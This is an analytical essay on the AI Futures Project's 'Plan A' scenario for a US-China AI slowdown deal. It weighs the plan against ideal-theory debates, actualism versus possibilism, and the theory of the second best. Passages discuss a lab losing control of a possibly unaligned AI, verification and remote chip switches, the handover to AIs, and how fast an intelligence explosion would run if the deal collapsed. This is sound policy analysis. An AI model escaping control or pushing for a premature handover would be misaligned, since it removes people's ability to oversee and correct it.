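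The plan can also serve as a standard of comparison, even if it is unlikely to be carried out. Kokotajlo gave several justifications for publishing it, and the one Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten remembers best is that it should be a floor. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, to weaken safety rules to compete with China, or to retrain workers who lose their jobs, voters can ask whether the proposal leads to an outcome as good as Plan A's, and demand something better if it does not.

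The comparison has to be fair, though, because a plan that a government carries out faithfully will beat almost any rival that real politicians carry out badly. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the writer Ramez Naam, a critic of the plan, who he thinks compares Plan A's restrictions with a world in which AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. The team's treatment of Plan B raises the same problem, but in Plan A's favour. They worry that a real government would skip Plan B's slowdown. They should apply the same doubt about follow-through to Plan A, and to some extent they do. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that their own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

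Another reason to plan for a willing government is that governments can become willing faster than anyone can write a plan. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only during crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Mowshowitz uses the pandemic as an example. In January 2020 he did not predict the unemployment benefits that the Trump administration would soon introduce, and he cites lockdowns and vaccine mandates as other measures that seemed impossible until governments suddenly adopted them. Plans take longer to write, and the AI Futures Project spent most of a year on its scenario. A commenter on the launch post calls such preparation "playing to our outs", a phrase from card games for playing as though the few cards that could save you will turn up. He wants a plan ready in case governments become willing,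 but he thinks Plan A is the wrong one because it requires companies to publish the research that he most wants to slow down.

### Scenario scrutiny

Assuming a willing government also lets the team find out whether the plan would work if someone tried it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay the AI Futures Project published while preparing the new scenario, explains the method. Someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next. They also ask whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If nobody can write such a story, the proposal is probably flawed.

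One of their examples is a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm they cause. In their 2027 scenario, an American company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but does not know whether the AI is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company goes ahead, it may lose control of the AI, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. Even if Congress had passed a strict liability law the year before, exactly as its supporters asked, the law would do little to resolve this dilemma. The team accept that liability might still help against other dangers or as part of a larger package.

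The method also exposed a mistake in their plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI systems became superhuman programmers. While writing the story, they realised that a robust agreement would depend on verification technology, much of which did not exist, so even a president who was eager to sign could not have made the plan work. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, which Alexander thinks would take one or two years to get ready.

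The test cannot show whether the president will be eager to sign, because the writers decide that themselves. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot stipulate the political change that the policy depends on. That is too strong as a general rule. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will stand assumes that the council will pay for it, and this is fine as long as nobody cites the calculation as evidence that the council will pay. The AI Futures Project makes a similar comparison with a construction firm's blueprint, which a client should ask to see before awarding a contract but which is not enough reason to award it.

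Friedman's objection has more force as a warning about readers. The team note that people tend to rate an event as more likely once they have imagined it in detail, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Ninety pages about a government that does the right thing could easily make such a government seem more likely than it is. The equilibrium rule ought to help here. The team say that a typical flaw in policy proposals is an actor who ignores its incentives for no apparent reason, and that any such departure needs an explicit explanation. Kokotajlo thinks the United States has less reason than China to want a deal because it is in the lead. By the team's rule, the American decision therefore most needs explaining, and growing public alarm explains only part of it.

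A war game might test whether an actor would choose well, which a written story cannot do. Kokotajlo hopes that AI policy will adopt war games, and he tells a story about the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of the Japanese navy's games before the battle, the officer playing the Americans had their fleet waiting to the north and inflicted a crushing defeat. The Japanese dismissed the result because they wrongly assumed the Americans did not know they were coming. A game about Plan A could have someone play the American president, with a real president's incentives, to see whether that player ever proposes the deal.

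Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, dislikes the whole genre of scenario plans. He thinks it is not very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that governments do better with strategies that keep their options open than with step-by-step plans. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Eisenhower's remark that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Plan A team expect events to depart from their plan, just as events quickly departed from the plans for the Normandy landings, but they think the Allies would have had no hope without a plan. They also say that coherent scenarios are very difficult to write, because ideas that seemed good on their own often conflicted with another part of the story.

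The Normandy comparison supports the team up to a point. The Allied planners assumed that their own armies would attack and tried to predict how the Germans would respond, the same mixture of assumptions as in Plan A. But those planners worked for commanders who could order the attack, and a nonprofit cannot give orders to a president. The team's point about coherence also only partly answers Krier. The need for a consistent story limits what can follow from a decision, but it limits the writers' choice of decisions much less.

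### What willingness does not supply

Advice is meant to settle what its recipient will try to do, so an adviser can assume that the recipient will try to follow it. But trying does not give the recipient new information, skill or authority, so a planner who assumes that the recipient will have these too needs a separate argument.

The timing of Plan A depends on knowing when superintelligence will arrive. In the scenario, the president acts in 2029, just before Larsen's median forecast of 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his own median had risen as high as 2030 but was back to about 2028. If he is right, a president who fully agreed with the plan and started in 2029 could be too late. The planner may assume that the president wants to act in time, but not that the president knows how much time there is. Even a plan for a willing government therefore needs an observable signal of when to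 act. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests something similar in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. People who disagree about the pace of AI would agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make both sides more open to a slowdown. Such a trigger would help only if it occurred before the intelligence explosion.

A government can also know what it wants and lack the competence to do it well. Plan A includes a heavy tax on AI persuasion, which Krier calls absurd. The team reply that they "don't love" this solution, and one of them says that finding a better way to implement it is among his top recommendations for future work. Until someone does, even willing tax officials would have to guess which of a chatbot's answers count as persuasion. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a similar doubt about the Consortium,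 arguing that when countries settle disagreements by bargaining power, there is little reason to expect wise decisions, even if all of them sincerely want the deal to succeed.

The proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada depends on a decision that Washington cannot make for Canada. Kyle Corbitt, another of the people Mowshowitz quotes, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, especially if Canada was chosen because it is a soft target for the Americans. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be especially hard if the economics worked out. They disagree about how Canadians would behave, and assuming that the American government acts well doesn't settle that. Plan A could still work if Canada refused, because the team also propose remote switches, and Kokotajlo thinks the deal would be riskier but still possible without either safeguard.

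## The case for starting from what actors will in fact do

A planner who assumes a willing government starts from a good outcome and works out what the government would have to do to reach it. Other theorists start from the options open now and what people are likely to do with each. The best-known defender of this approach is the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who thinks political philosophers have spent too much effort describing perfectly just societies.

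### Comparing options without an ideal

In his lecture *The Idea of Justice* (not the 2009 book of the same title), Sen (2008) argues that we can compare options without identifying the ideal one. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world doesn't help us find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley, and someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture. Sen also compares the United States when more than 40 million people lacked medical insurance with the same country after it had solved only that problem. Neither is perfectly just, but we can hardly call them equally unjust.

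Sen also denies that knowing the ideal is enough to rank the alternatives. Societies fall short of the ideal in different ways, so ranking them by their distance from it requires weighing one kind of failing against another. If one society restricts liberty and another distributes income unfairly, we can't work out which is closer to the ideal from a description of the perfect society alone.

Plans for AI have the same difficulty. Suppose one proposal would have the United States admit Chinese inspectors but let companies keep their research secret, and another would have it make companies publish their research but keep the inspectors out. Each proposal keeps one of Plan A's main features and drops another. Someone who knows Plan A in detail still has to work out what each proposal would lead to, and once she has done that, she can compare them without Plan A.

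Philosophers sympathetic to Simmons reply that a climber who wants to reach the highest peak, and not merely a higher one, needs to know which mountain is Everest. David Schmidtz answers on Sen's behalf that full justice does not exist, so there is no highest peak to look for. Many people who worry about AI may not need to identify a highest peak either, because they want to avoid extinction and can reject a route that risks it without agreeing on the best possible future.

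The ideal matters more when a society has to accept a loss now for a much later gain. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) gives the example of sacrificing one generation to make later ones more just, and argues that we cannot think such cases through without a theory of perfect justice. Plan A's long pause would require a milder sacrifice of this kind, since people would wait years for the benefits of superintelligence, and whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what comes after it.

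Valentini (2010), in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, objects that Sen misdescribes Rawls, his main target, because Rawls's principles do not pick out one perfect set of institutions. Fair equality of opportunity, for example, may require affirmative action in a society with racial prejudice but rule it out in a society without any. An ideal principle can therefore require different policies in good and bad circumstances. Plan A's "buy time" could similarly imply a treaty for a cooperative government and something more modest for an obstructive one.

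### When the ideal adds nothing

The political theorist David Wiens shows that Sen has not proved ideals useless by comparing them to a travel guide, which can be useful even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good holiday. In *Against Ideal Guidance*, Wiens (2014) tries to prove the stronger claim that an ideal gives us no information about what to aim for in the real world. The philosophers Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticized his argument, and in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, Wiens (2022) accepted that they were largely right and offered a simpler version.

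In the new version, a theorist judges societies by a standard made up of values such as liberty and welfare and their relative importance. She imagines societies under favourable assumptions, for example that everyone wants to follow the rules, and picks the best one. Its principles are I, for ideal. The principles of the best society that people could really bring about are F, for feasible. We should try to achieve F in the long run, so I is useful as a target only if we can learn something about F from it.

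Suppose first that people could put I into practice. It might still differ from F, the best achievable society, because the theorist considered only societies that met her favourable assumptions, and F might not meet them. To check whether I and F are the same, she has to find F. Now suppose people could not put I into practice. She might look for the closest achievable approximation to it, but she can't know that this is the best achievable option without finding F. In both cases her work on I was redundant.

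Wiens applies similar reasoning to people who judge reforms against an ideal. The right balance between values depends on circumstances, so restrictions on freedom that make sense in a very unequal society may be wrong in a more equal one. An ideal sets the balance for good circumstances, so someone judging reforms in bad circumstances has to work it out again.

He still allows that people might do best by aiming at an ideal they should not expect to reach, but anyone who claims this has to compare the likely results of aiming at it with those of aiming elsewhere. He also thinks idealized models can help us understand our own concepts, a use that Wiens defends in a 2025 book.

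The AI Futures Project do some of what Wiens asks by comparing Plan A with four alternatives. His argument lets readers supply their own definition of what is achievable. If we follow Estlund and count whatever the members of a government could do if they chose, Plan A may be achievable, and perhaps even the best achievable option. In that case, Wiens gives the team no reason to aim for less. His argument is about what is possible, so critics who say that the United States would never keep the deal need a separate argument about what it would do.

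### What idealized agents hide

The philosopher Charles Mills objected to ideal theory on the basis of how people really behave. His *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005) attacks what he saw as "reliance on idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". Brännmark's *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* (2025) lists the six features by which Mills recognises such theory. It treats people as equal and interchangeable individuals, credits them with unrealistic abilities, and includes little about past or present oppression. It describes institutions without regard to how real ones disadvantage women, the poor and racial minorities. It assumes that little besides self-interest and the difficulty of the subject keeps citizens from understanding their society, and that they all comply with its rules.

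A theorist who assumes, for example, that courts and employers treat everyone fairly has no reason to ask why real ones do not, though their unfairness is what most needs explaining. Mills called such theories ideology because he thought they help to preserve injustice by masking it, whatever the theorists intend.

In Plan A, American conduct most needs explaining, because the president accepts the inspections that Washington refuses in Plans B, C and D. A reader who shares Mills's concerns would ask who benefits from the usual refusal, perhaps companies with secrets to protect or politicians who gain from looking tough, and what would have to change before they dropped their opposition. They might also notice that the idealized actor is the most powerful country in the world, while its rivals scheme and cheat. Plan A does not claim that America is wiser than China, but readers may remember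 how each country behaves and forget that this behavior was stipulated.

Mills's critics think he is wrong to blame idealization itself. In *Uncommon Features*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò follows Leif Hancox-Li in holding that idealized models do not, strictly speaking, make claims about the actual world. People make those claims when they use the models, so the use is to blame for any distortion. Brännmark doubts that leaving things out is always safer than idealizing. A description of human decisions that omits biases and mental shortcuts portrays an overly rational person without asserting anything false. He also cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argues that we can ask how closely an idealized model approximates reality because the model is complete, while a model with parts missing may give us no picture to compare. This counts in Plan A's favour, because its government does specific things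 in specific years, and a critic can compare these with the real government's record. A strategy that goes no further than "policymakers should cooperate" has no such detail to check.

### Professor Procrastinate

Suppose a critic concludes from the record that the government would fail to follow through. Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether this changes what the government ought to do. Actualists hold that what you ought to do now depends partly on what you would in fact do later, while possibilists hold that it depends only on what you could do.

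Their standard case comes from the philosopher Holly Smith, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in an influential 1986 defence of actualism. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes a graduate student who asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate accepts and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate offer. If she accepts and never does the review, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to review the paper, but if she accepts, she will freely choose not to.

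Actualists and possibilists agree about what she is able to do. Actualists say she ought to decline, because the student will in fact be better off if she does. Possibilists say she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to her.

Possibilists object that actualists let people off too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty to help merely by being unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but actualists seem to have to say that he ought to kill one person today. Actualists reply that if the student's life depended on the review, possibilists would still have to say that Procrastinate ought to accept, even though the student would die as a result. Possibilists usually answer that she has two kinds of duty. She ought to accept and do the review, but if she is not going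 to do it, she ought to decline.

The debate also bears on advisers. A friend who knows Procrastinate well would surely tell her to decline, and actualists take this as evidence that she ought to. The possibilist Fred Feldman disagrees. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and who must turn right to save hundreds of lives. We should not tell the child to turn right, but he still ought to turn right. So even a possibilist can think that good advice sometimes differs from what someone ought to do. This weakens the defence of Plan A that rests on the difference between advising and predicting, because publishing a plan is itself an act, and the AI Futures Project have to consider its effects on the government they actually have.

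Jackson and Pargetter hold both that Procrastinate ought to accept and review the paper and that she ought not to accept. The two judgments answer different questions. Accepting and reviewing is the best whole course of action open to her, but declining is the best thing she can do right now, given what she would do after accepting. This view requires them to give up the principle that if you ought to do two things together, you ought to do each of them. Critics add that Procrastinate still doesn't know which judgment to act on when the student is waiting for an answer.

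### A government that would sign and then withdraw

A government could be in Procrastinate's position if it signed a demanding AI deal that it would later abandon. The summary in PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* gives the conditions for such cases. The agent can do something well, do it badly or not do it at all. Doing it well is best, doing it badly is worst, and the agent will in fact do it badly.

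The American government could sign Plan A's deal and keep it, sign and withdraw, or refuse to sign. Keeping the deal is best, according to Plan A. Withdrawal could well be worse than refusal, because the race would restart with more compute. But Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, calls the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation" and thinks that poor versions could lead to better ones. If he is right, even a badly kept deal may be better than none, and actualists and possibilists would both tell the government to sign. Mutually assured compute destruction is also meant to make a collapse of the deal less dangerous.

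It is also uncertain whether the government would withdraw. Philosophers usually assume, for simplicity, that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* develops a solution for people who think that free choice requires an open future, in which there may be no such fact yet. A government adviser in practice always deals with chances, because even the best-informed analyst can't know who will win the elections of 2032 and 2036.

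Whether to sign a deal depends on both the chance that it lasts and the harm done if it collapses. Suppose a deal that lasts is worth 100, no deal is worth 40, and a deal that collapses is worth minus 50. If *p* is the chance that the deal lasts, signing is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which is more than 40 only if *p* is above 60 per cent. If safeguards raised the value of a collapse to zero, signing would be better whenever *p* was above 40 per cent. The team's own estimate of *p* for the first ten years is about 52 per cent, so on these invented values the government should refuse a deal without safeguards and sign one with them. A possibilist would object that the government should not treat its own future conduct as a gamble. That objection is fair for the part of the risk that comes from American choices, but not for the part that comes from China's.

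Whether possibilists and actualists disagree also depends on who "the government" is. Barack Obama's administration agreed a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Obama could not have kept the United States in the deal after he left office, so both possibilists and actualists would treat Trump's decision as part of Obama's circumstances. They would disagree only if we treated the United States as a single agent that lasts through many presidencies. Plan A does treat it that way, but the president who decides whether to sign will have at most eight years in office.

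### What a government can secure now

Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross have developed different versions of a middle view called securitism. Roughly, a future action counts among your options only if you could now form an intention that would lead you to do it. Suppose Procrastinate would do the review if she sincerely resolved to, and would break her promise only because she would accept while already planning not to do it. Securitists say she ought to accept and do the review, because whether she does it depends only on what she chooses now. If no resolution she could make today would last until the deadline, they say she ought to decline.

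Securitism blocks the worst excuses. A president who refuses a deal because "we would only break it", while personally intending to break it, can change that intention and so has no excuse. But a sincere president whose successors will probably withdraw should count only the part of the deal that can be made to last. Critics reply that securitism still excuses people whose bad dispositions are firm enough to defeat any resolution, and that it therefore sometimes requires terrible acts.

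Ross found a further problem with Portmore's version. In a case like his, Sally is a good person now, but Satanists will kidnap her and corrupt her character. Whatever she intends today, the best she can ensure is that in five years she will kill only one person, even though she will still be able to kill nobody when the day comes. Portmore's view implies that today she ought to kill one person later, but that on the day she ought to kill nobody. Ross revised the theory so that she ought not to kill anyone at either time. Similarly, negotiators who design a deal in 2029 to survive a government's breach in 2034 do not give anyone permission to commit the breach.

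The useful part of securitism for planners is its instruction to look for steps that make good conduct last. One such step is to pass a law, because a new president can reverse an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Treaties are harder to make but not always much harder to leave. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate approved it. Physical arrangements may survive an election better than legal ones. If China already holds a switch that disables new American chips, a new president cannot undo that by signing a document.

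Verification is usually meant to catch the other side cheating, but it can also help a government that doubts its own successors. If foreign inspectors are already in American data centres, a president who wants to cheat has to expel them first, which everyone will notice. The political damage then falls on the president who breaks the deal, not on whoever is in office when a secret project comes to light. It also makes sense to divide the deal into stages that are each worth having even if the next never happens.

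Possibilists have less reason to ask for these steps. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could give his spare money to charity tomorrow whether he plays video games tonight or reads the philosopher Peter Singer, but who will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilists must allow him to play games, because he could still give tomorrow, while actualists tell him to read. Likewise, a possibilist adviser to the United States might see nothing wrong with signing a deal without an enforcement law, since later governments could keep the deal anyway.

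Binding a government in advance still requires an idealization, because somebody has to choose well enough to pass the law or admit the inspectors. But the planner then assumes perhaps two years of good choices, which is easier to believe than the eleven Plan A assumes. The drawback is that if the deal's rules turn out to be bad for safety, a president who sees this will find them harder to change.

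### Ngo's objection to the "optimistic forecast"

Planners who mix what a government could do with what it probably would do need to tell readers which is which. Richard Ngo thinks *AI 2040* fails to do this. The AI Futures Project paid him to criticize drafts of the scenario and invited him to publish his remaining objections alongside it in July 2026. Mowshowitz gives the title of Ngo's critique as *Selective Optimism*.

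Ngo calls the scenario an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. He grants that a story can show how the many details of a good future fit together, but he objects that readers cannot tell which details the authors want, which they are neutral about, and which they dislike but included for realism. His main example is the handover to AIs in 2040. The authors might think it the best outcome imaginable, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or merely one that is easy to persuade people to aim for. Ngo would want a far slower handover, because he thinks the scenario moves too fast for most people to understand the handover and consent to it. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and the handover comes a year later.

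Another example is the speed of progress during the slowdown, which the scenario describes as "five centuries in five years". Ngo doubts that anyone wants this much change so quickly. He suggests that even people who favour fast AI development often do so because they don't expect it to go that fast.

He concludes that anyone who writes an optimistic forecast has to decide how much better than the likely outcome to make it, and that this choice influences what other people regard as possible. If the authors say that a slower path was not politically feasible, they make it look less feasible, and opponents can then say that even the safety advocates want rapid progress. Ngo similarly thinks the scenario's treatment of the race with China could be self-fulfilling. He advised the team to remove every date after the start of the deal, because the pace from then on should depend on research results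 and on what citizens vote for. The team kept the dates, including one in the title.

The team has answered parts of this. Thomas Larsen points readers to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones, and Kokotajlo's rule for telling predictions from recommendations also helps. Kokotajlo told Ngo that he was sympathetic to the criticisms, but not to a further charge that the team had uncritically accepted a sudden leap in AI capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, the team would also prefer a slower handover. Mowshowitz defends the format, saying that a story has to follow one path out of many and that if the team had removed the dates, critics would have complained about that first.

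The supplement helps those who read it, but the preference for a slower handover is awkward for the authors, because the scenario is meant to recommend and its America makes the handover in 2040, earlier than they would like. They may have good reasons, such as a fear that the deal would not hold for much longer. But they recommend admitting Chinese inspectors, which Kokotajlo thinks America will be reluctant to accept, whether or not it is likely, and they give up a slower handover because it is unlikely. A possibilist would recommend both, and an actualist might recommend neither. The authors can defend a position in between, but they would have to explain, for each choice, why they held out for what was best or settled for what was likely.

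## The case that a partly followed plan can be worse than no plan

A government that carries out only part of a good plan can do more harm than one that never starts, because the steps of a plan often depend on one another. Economists studying markets explained this problem in the 1950s.

### The theorem of the second best

Under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets are efficient, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Real economies never meet all of these conditions, because they contain monopolies, taxes and pollution. Meeting more of the conditions, for instance by breaking up a monopoly or abolishing a tariff, may not make an economy more efficient while others remain unmet.

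The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that this piecemeal approach is unreliable. If something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions, meeting the others is in general no longer best, even when it is possible. They noted that economists in separate fields kept rediscovering this, each time with surprise and doubt.

David Wiens, the critic of ideal guidance, goes through the proof in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019). Suppose that an economy produces *n* goods. *F* is the total welfare people get from a mix of goods, and the equation *G* = 0 describes the mixes that the economy can produce. The best mix satisfies this condition for every good *i*, compared with a reference good *n*:

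*F*ᵢ / *F*ₙ = *G*ᵢ / *G*ₙ

Here *F*ᵢ is the extra welfare from a little more of good *i*, and *G*ᵢ is the productive capacity it uses. The left side is the rate at which consumers would swap the two goods, and the right side is the rate at which producers can switch from making one to the other. If people would give up three bananas for an apple, and growers could produce another apple by growing only two fewer bananas, then growers should grow more apples.

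Now suppose that a monopoly keeps the price of good 1 too high, so that *F*₁/*F*ₙ is stuck at *k* times *G*₁/*G*ₙ, where *k* is not 1. Maximising welfare again, with this obstacle as an extra constraint, gives a different condition for each of the other goods:

*F*ᵢ / *F*ₙ = (*G*ᵢ / *G*ₙ) × (1 + *μH*ᵢ/*βG*ᵢ) / (1 + *μH*ₙ/*βG*ₙ)

The multipliers *β* and *μ* measure how much welfare would change if the production limit and the obstacle loosened slightly, and *H*ᵢ measures how a little more of good *i* would disturb the stuck relationship. The old condition still holds only if the last fraction equals 1, which would be a coincidence in an economy with thousands of interconnected goods.

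Under the theorem, meeting one more condition may or may not do harm, and nobody can tell which without examining the case. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey 2012) gives figures for an economy with three goods that matter equally to consumers. If the government cannot remove a 10 per cent tax on one good, abolishing a tax of 9.6 per cent or less on another lowers welfare, even though ideally that good would not be taxed. If the permanent tax is 100 per cent, abolishing any tax of up to 61 per cent on the other good lowers welfare. The permanent tax already drives people away from the first good, and making another good cheaper draws them further away.

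### A polluting monopoly

Two faults in a single market can offset each other. Suppose one firm supplies all of a region's cement and sells *Q* units at a price of 100 − *Q*. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 60 worth of damage through pollution. Buyers value *Q* units at 100*Q* − *Q*²/2 in total, so welfare after both costs is 20*Q* − *Q*²/2. Welfare is highest, at 200, when the firm makes 20 units.

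With no tax on pollution, the monopolist ignores the damage and expands until the extra revenue from one more unit, 100 − 2*Q*, falls to its own cost of 20. It makes 40 units, and welfare is zero. If regulators break up the monopoly, competing firms expand until the price falls to 20. They make 80 units, and welfare falls to minus 1,600. Buyers gain 2,400 from cheaper cement, but the extra pollution does 2,400 of damage, and the monopolist's profit of 1,600 disappears.

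A pollution tax of 60 raises the cost of each unit to 80, and this time ending the monopoly helps.

| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| No pollution tax | 40 units, welfare 0 | 80 units, welfare −1,600 |
| Pollution tax of 60 | 10 units, welfare 150 | 20 units, welfare 200 |

A reformer's plan to tax pollution and end the monopoly is good. If she starts with the tax, each step is an improvement, so losing office halfway does no damage. But if she ends the monopoly first and loses office before introducing the tax, she leaves the region much worse off than she found it.

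The best tax also depends on whether the monopoly stays. The textbook tax equals the damage, which is 60. But a monopolist already restricts output, so a tax of 40 is enough to bring it down to the ideal 20 units and raise welfare to 200. A reformer who knows the monopoly is permanent but still imposes the textbook tax gets only 150.

### From markets to politics

Robert Goodin brought the theorem into political philosophy in *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995). He imagines a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If the dealer has none, the buyer may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford matches the ideal on two of three features and the Mercedes on none. Goodin thinks political ideals can work the same way. We might want liberty, equality, fraternity and prosperity all at once, but fraternity may depend on people being poor.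 He cites an observer of the Eritrean independence war, in which guerrillas carried no spare clothes because villagers would swap clean ones for their dirty ones. Villagers could probably be relied on to do this only while nobody owned many clothes.

Philosophers later used the theorem as a general objection to ideal theory, arguing that we should not necessarily follow an ideal's principles if the favourable assumptions behind it don't hold. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, thinks this is a misreading. The theorem applies when people fail to satisfy one of the ideal's own principles, not when a background assumption turns out to be false. A critic of Plan A therefore cannot invoke the theorem merely because the scenario's America is unrealistically wise. The critic has to name a part of the plan that won't be carried out and show that the remaining parts depend on it.

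Wiens's 2019 paper narrows the condition further. He imagines a society whose value is its freedom multiplied by its equality multiplied by its security, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where having more of one means giving up some of the others. The ideal is about 0.67 for freedom and 0.76 for each of the others. If something caps equality at 0.6, the society should keep freedom where it was and raise security to 0.96, and the ideal rule for balancing freedom against security still holds. But if something forces the ratio of freedom to security to be twice what that rule allows, the ideal rule for balancing freedom against *equality* is no longer right either, even though the society could still follow it. So falling short on one part of an ideal may call for only an ordinary adjustment. The theorem's warning applies when two parts that should stay in proportion get out of proportion.

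Gerald Gaus reached a related conclusion in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) by picturing politics as mountain climbing. In his later summary of the model (Gaus 2018), height represents how just a society is, and sideways position represents how closely its arrangements resemble those of the ideal. The landscape is rugged because laws and institutions interact, so a society climbing towards the ideal may reach the top of a small hill and have to become less just before it can climb the next one.

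Gaus calls the resulting dilemma "The Choice". The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes him as saying that people have to choose between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of an ideal. A review from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, uses Lenin as an example of someone who understood the dilemma and chose the ideal. Revolutionaries like him fought reforms that helped workers, because contented workers would not overthrow the system. Tens of millions of people died as conditions got worse, and the improvement that was supposed to follow never came.

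People don't always have to choose between improving things now and moving towards the ideal, because some steps do both. The reformer who starts with the pollution tax never has to make things worse along the way. For any ambitious plan, it is worth finding out which stages would be worse than the starting point and how likely people are to stop at one of them.

### When half a plan is still worth having

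Some plans have parts that work independently, and for those plans the theorem gives no reason to worry about doing only some of the parts. Wiens describes a patient whose doctor prescribes an ounce each of two medicines. They work best together, but up to an ounce, more of either is always better than less, so a patient who can get only half the dose of one should still take all of the other. Economists state the general condition by saying that *F* and *G* are "separable", which roughly means that the goods in question don't affect the trade-off that has gone wrong. In the formula above, if two goods both have an *H* of zero, the original condition between them still holds.

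The philosopher Schwarz argues in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that this exception covers a lot. If we describe outcomes by the things that are good in themselves, and each adds value regardless of the others, then we should still get as much of each as we can. Goodin similarly notes that the problem arises particularly when people describe ideals by surface features such as open borders or a market economy, though he adds that it also arises for basic values that are not independent of one another. Schwarz's point is also less useful to planners than to philosophers, because plans consist of means such as treaties, inspections and factories, and the value of a means usually depends on what else people do.

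Planners often don't know which way the missing part of a plan shifts the best setting of the other parts. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that they should then follow the ideal rule anyway. If the best setting is equally likely to have moved up or down, and mistakes do more harm the further one strays, then a departure in either direction loses more on average than it gains. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replies that Ng has assumed policymakers who start from the ideal. Real policymakers start somewhere else, and by Ng's reasoning they should stay there. Lipsey doesn't endorse staying put as a general rule either, because he doubts that the harm from mistakes keeps growing at the same pace. In AI policy, staying put is also hardly possible, because developers go on racing if governments do nothing.

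Several parts of Plan A look more like the medicines than like the cement market. One is a proposed limit on the gap between the models that AI companies use internally and those they release. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* favors this limit even though it rejects the deal. Safety research and better verification technology would also be useful whether or not China ever signed anything. The growth of computing power looks more like the cement market.

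### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought makes the most detailed argument that a broken Plan A could be worse than none. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), he compares the world to a city that has halted a fire at its gates. The citizens then put up enormous buildings to help them study the fire and let it in safely, but build them from dry tinder.

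If the deal collapsed, the compute built while it held would make a software-driven intelligence explosion much faster. Under the deal, countries hold software back from about 2030 but keep building data centres. The AI Futures Project expect the world's stock of compute to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. They also estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after a collapse in 2040.

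Unused algorithms add to the danger. Companies under the deal may study new algorithms but must publish them, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that left the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. Over the years, more companies and countries also acquire enough compute and knowledge to attempt an intelligence explosion.

Davidson concludes that if the deal collapses, the race that follows will be faster and more dangerous than the one it postponed. Davidson also concludes that the deal is more likely to collapse, because anyone who cheated could have superintelligence within a week, and any government that suspects another of cheating has a reason to break the deal first.

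Building data centres is like ending the monopoly in the cement example, and the deal is like the pollution tax. More compute helps while the deal holds, because developers can get better AI by running very large models whose reasoning people can read, without using riskier designs. If the deal ends, developers still have a large amount of compute but nothing restrains its use, like competition without the tax. Davidson doesn't mention Lipsey and Lancaster, but his finding that compute and the means of controlling it have to grow in proportion is the kind of constraint Wiens describes.

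The figures may overstate the danger. Some research steps take a fixed time however many chips are available, such as waiting a week for the result of an experiment, so a year of progress may not fit into a day. Compute also builds up gradually. On the team's growth figures, it would grow about fivefold in the first year, so a collapse in 2031 would bring an intelligence explosion only about three times faster. But even if the 25-fold speed-up is several times too high, governments could still have very little time to respond.

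### Would either state carry out the threat?
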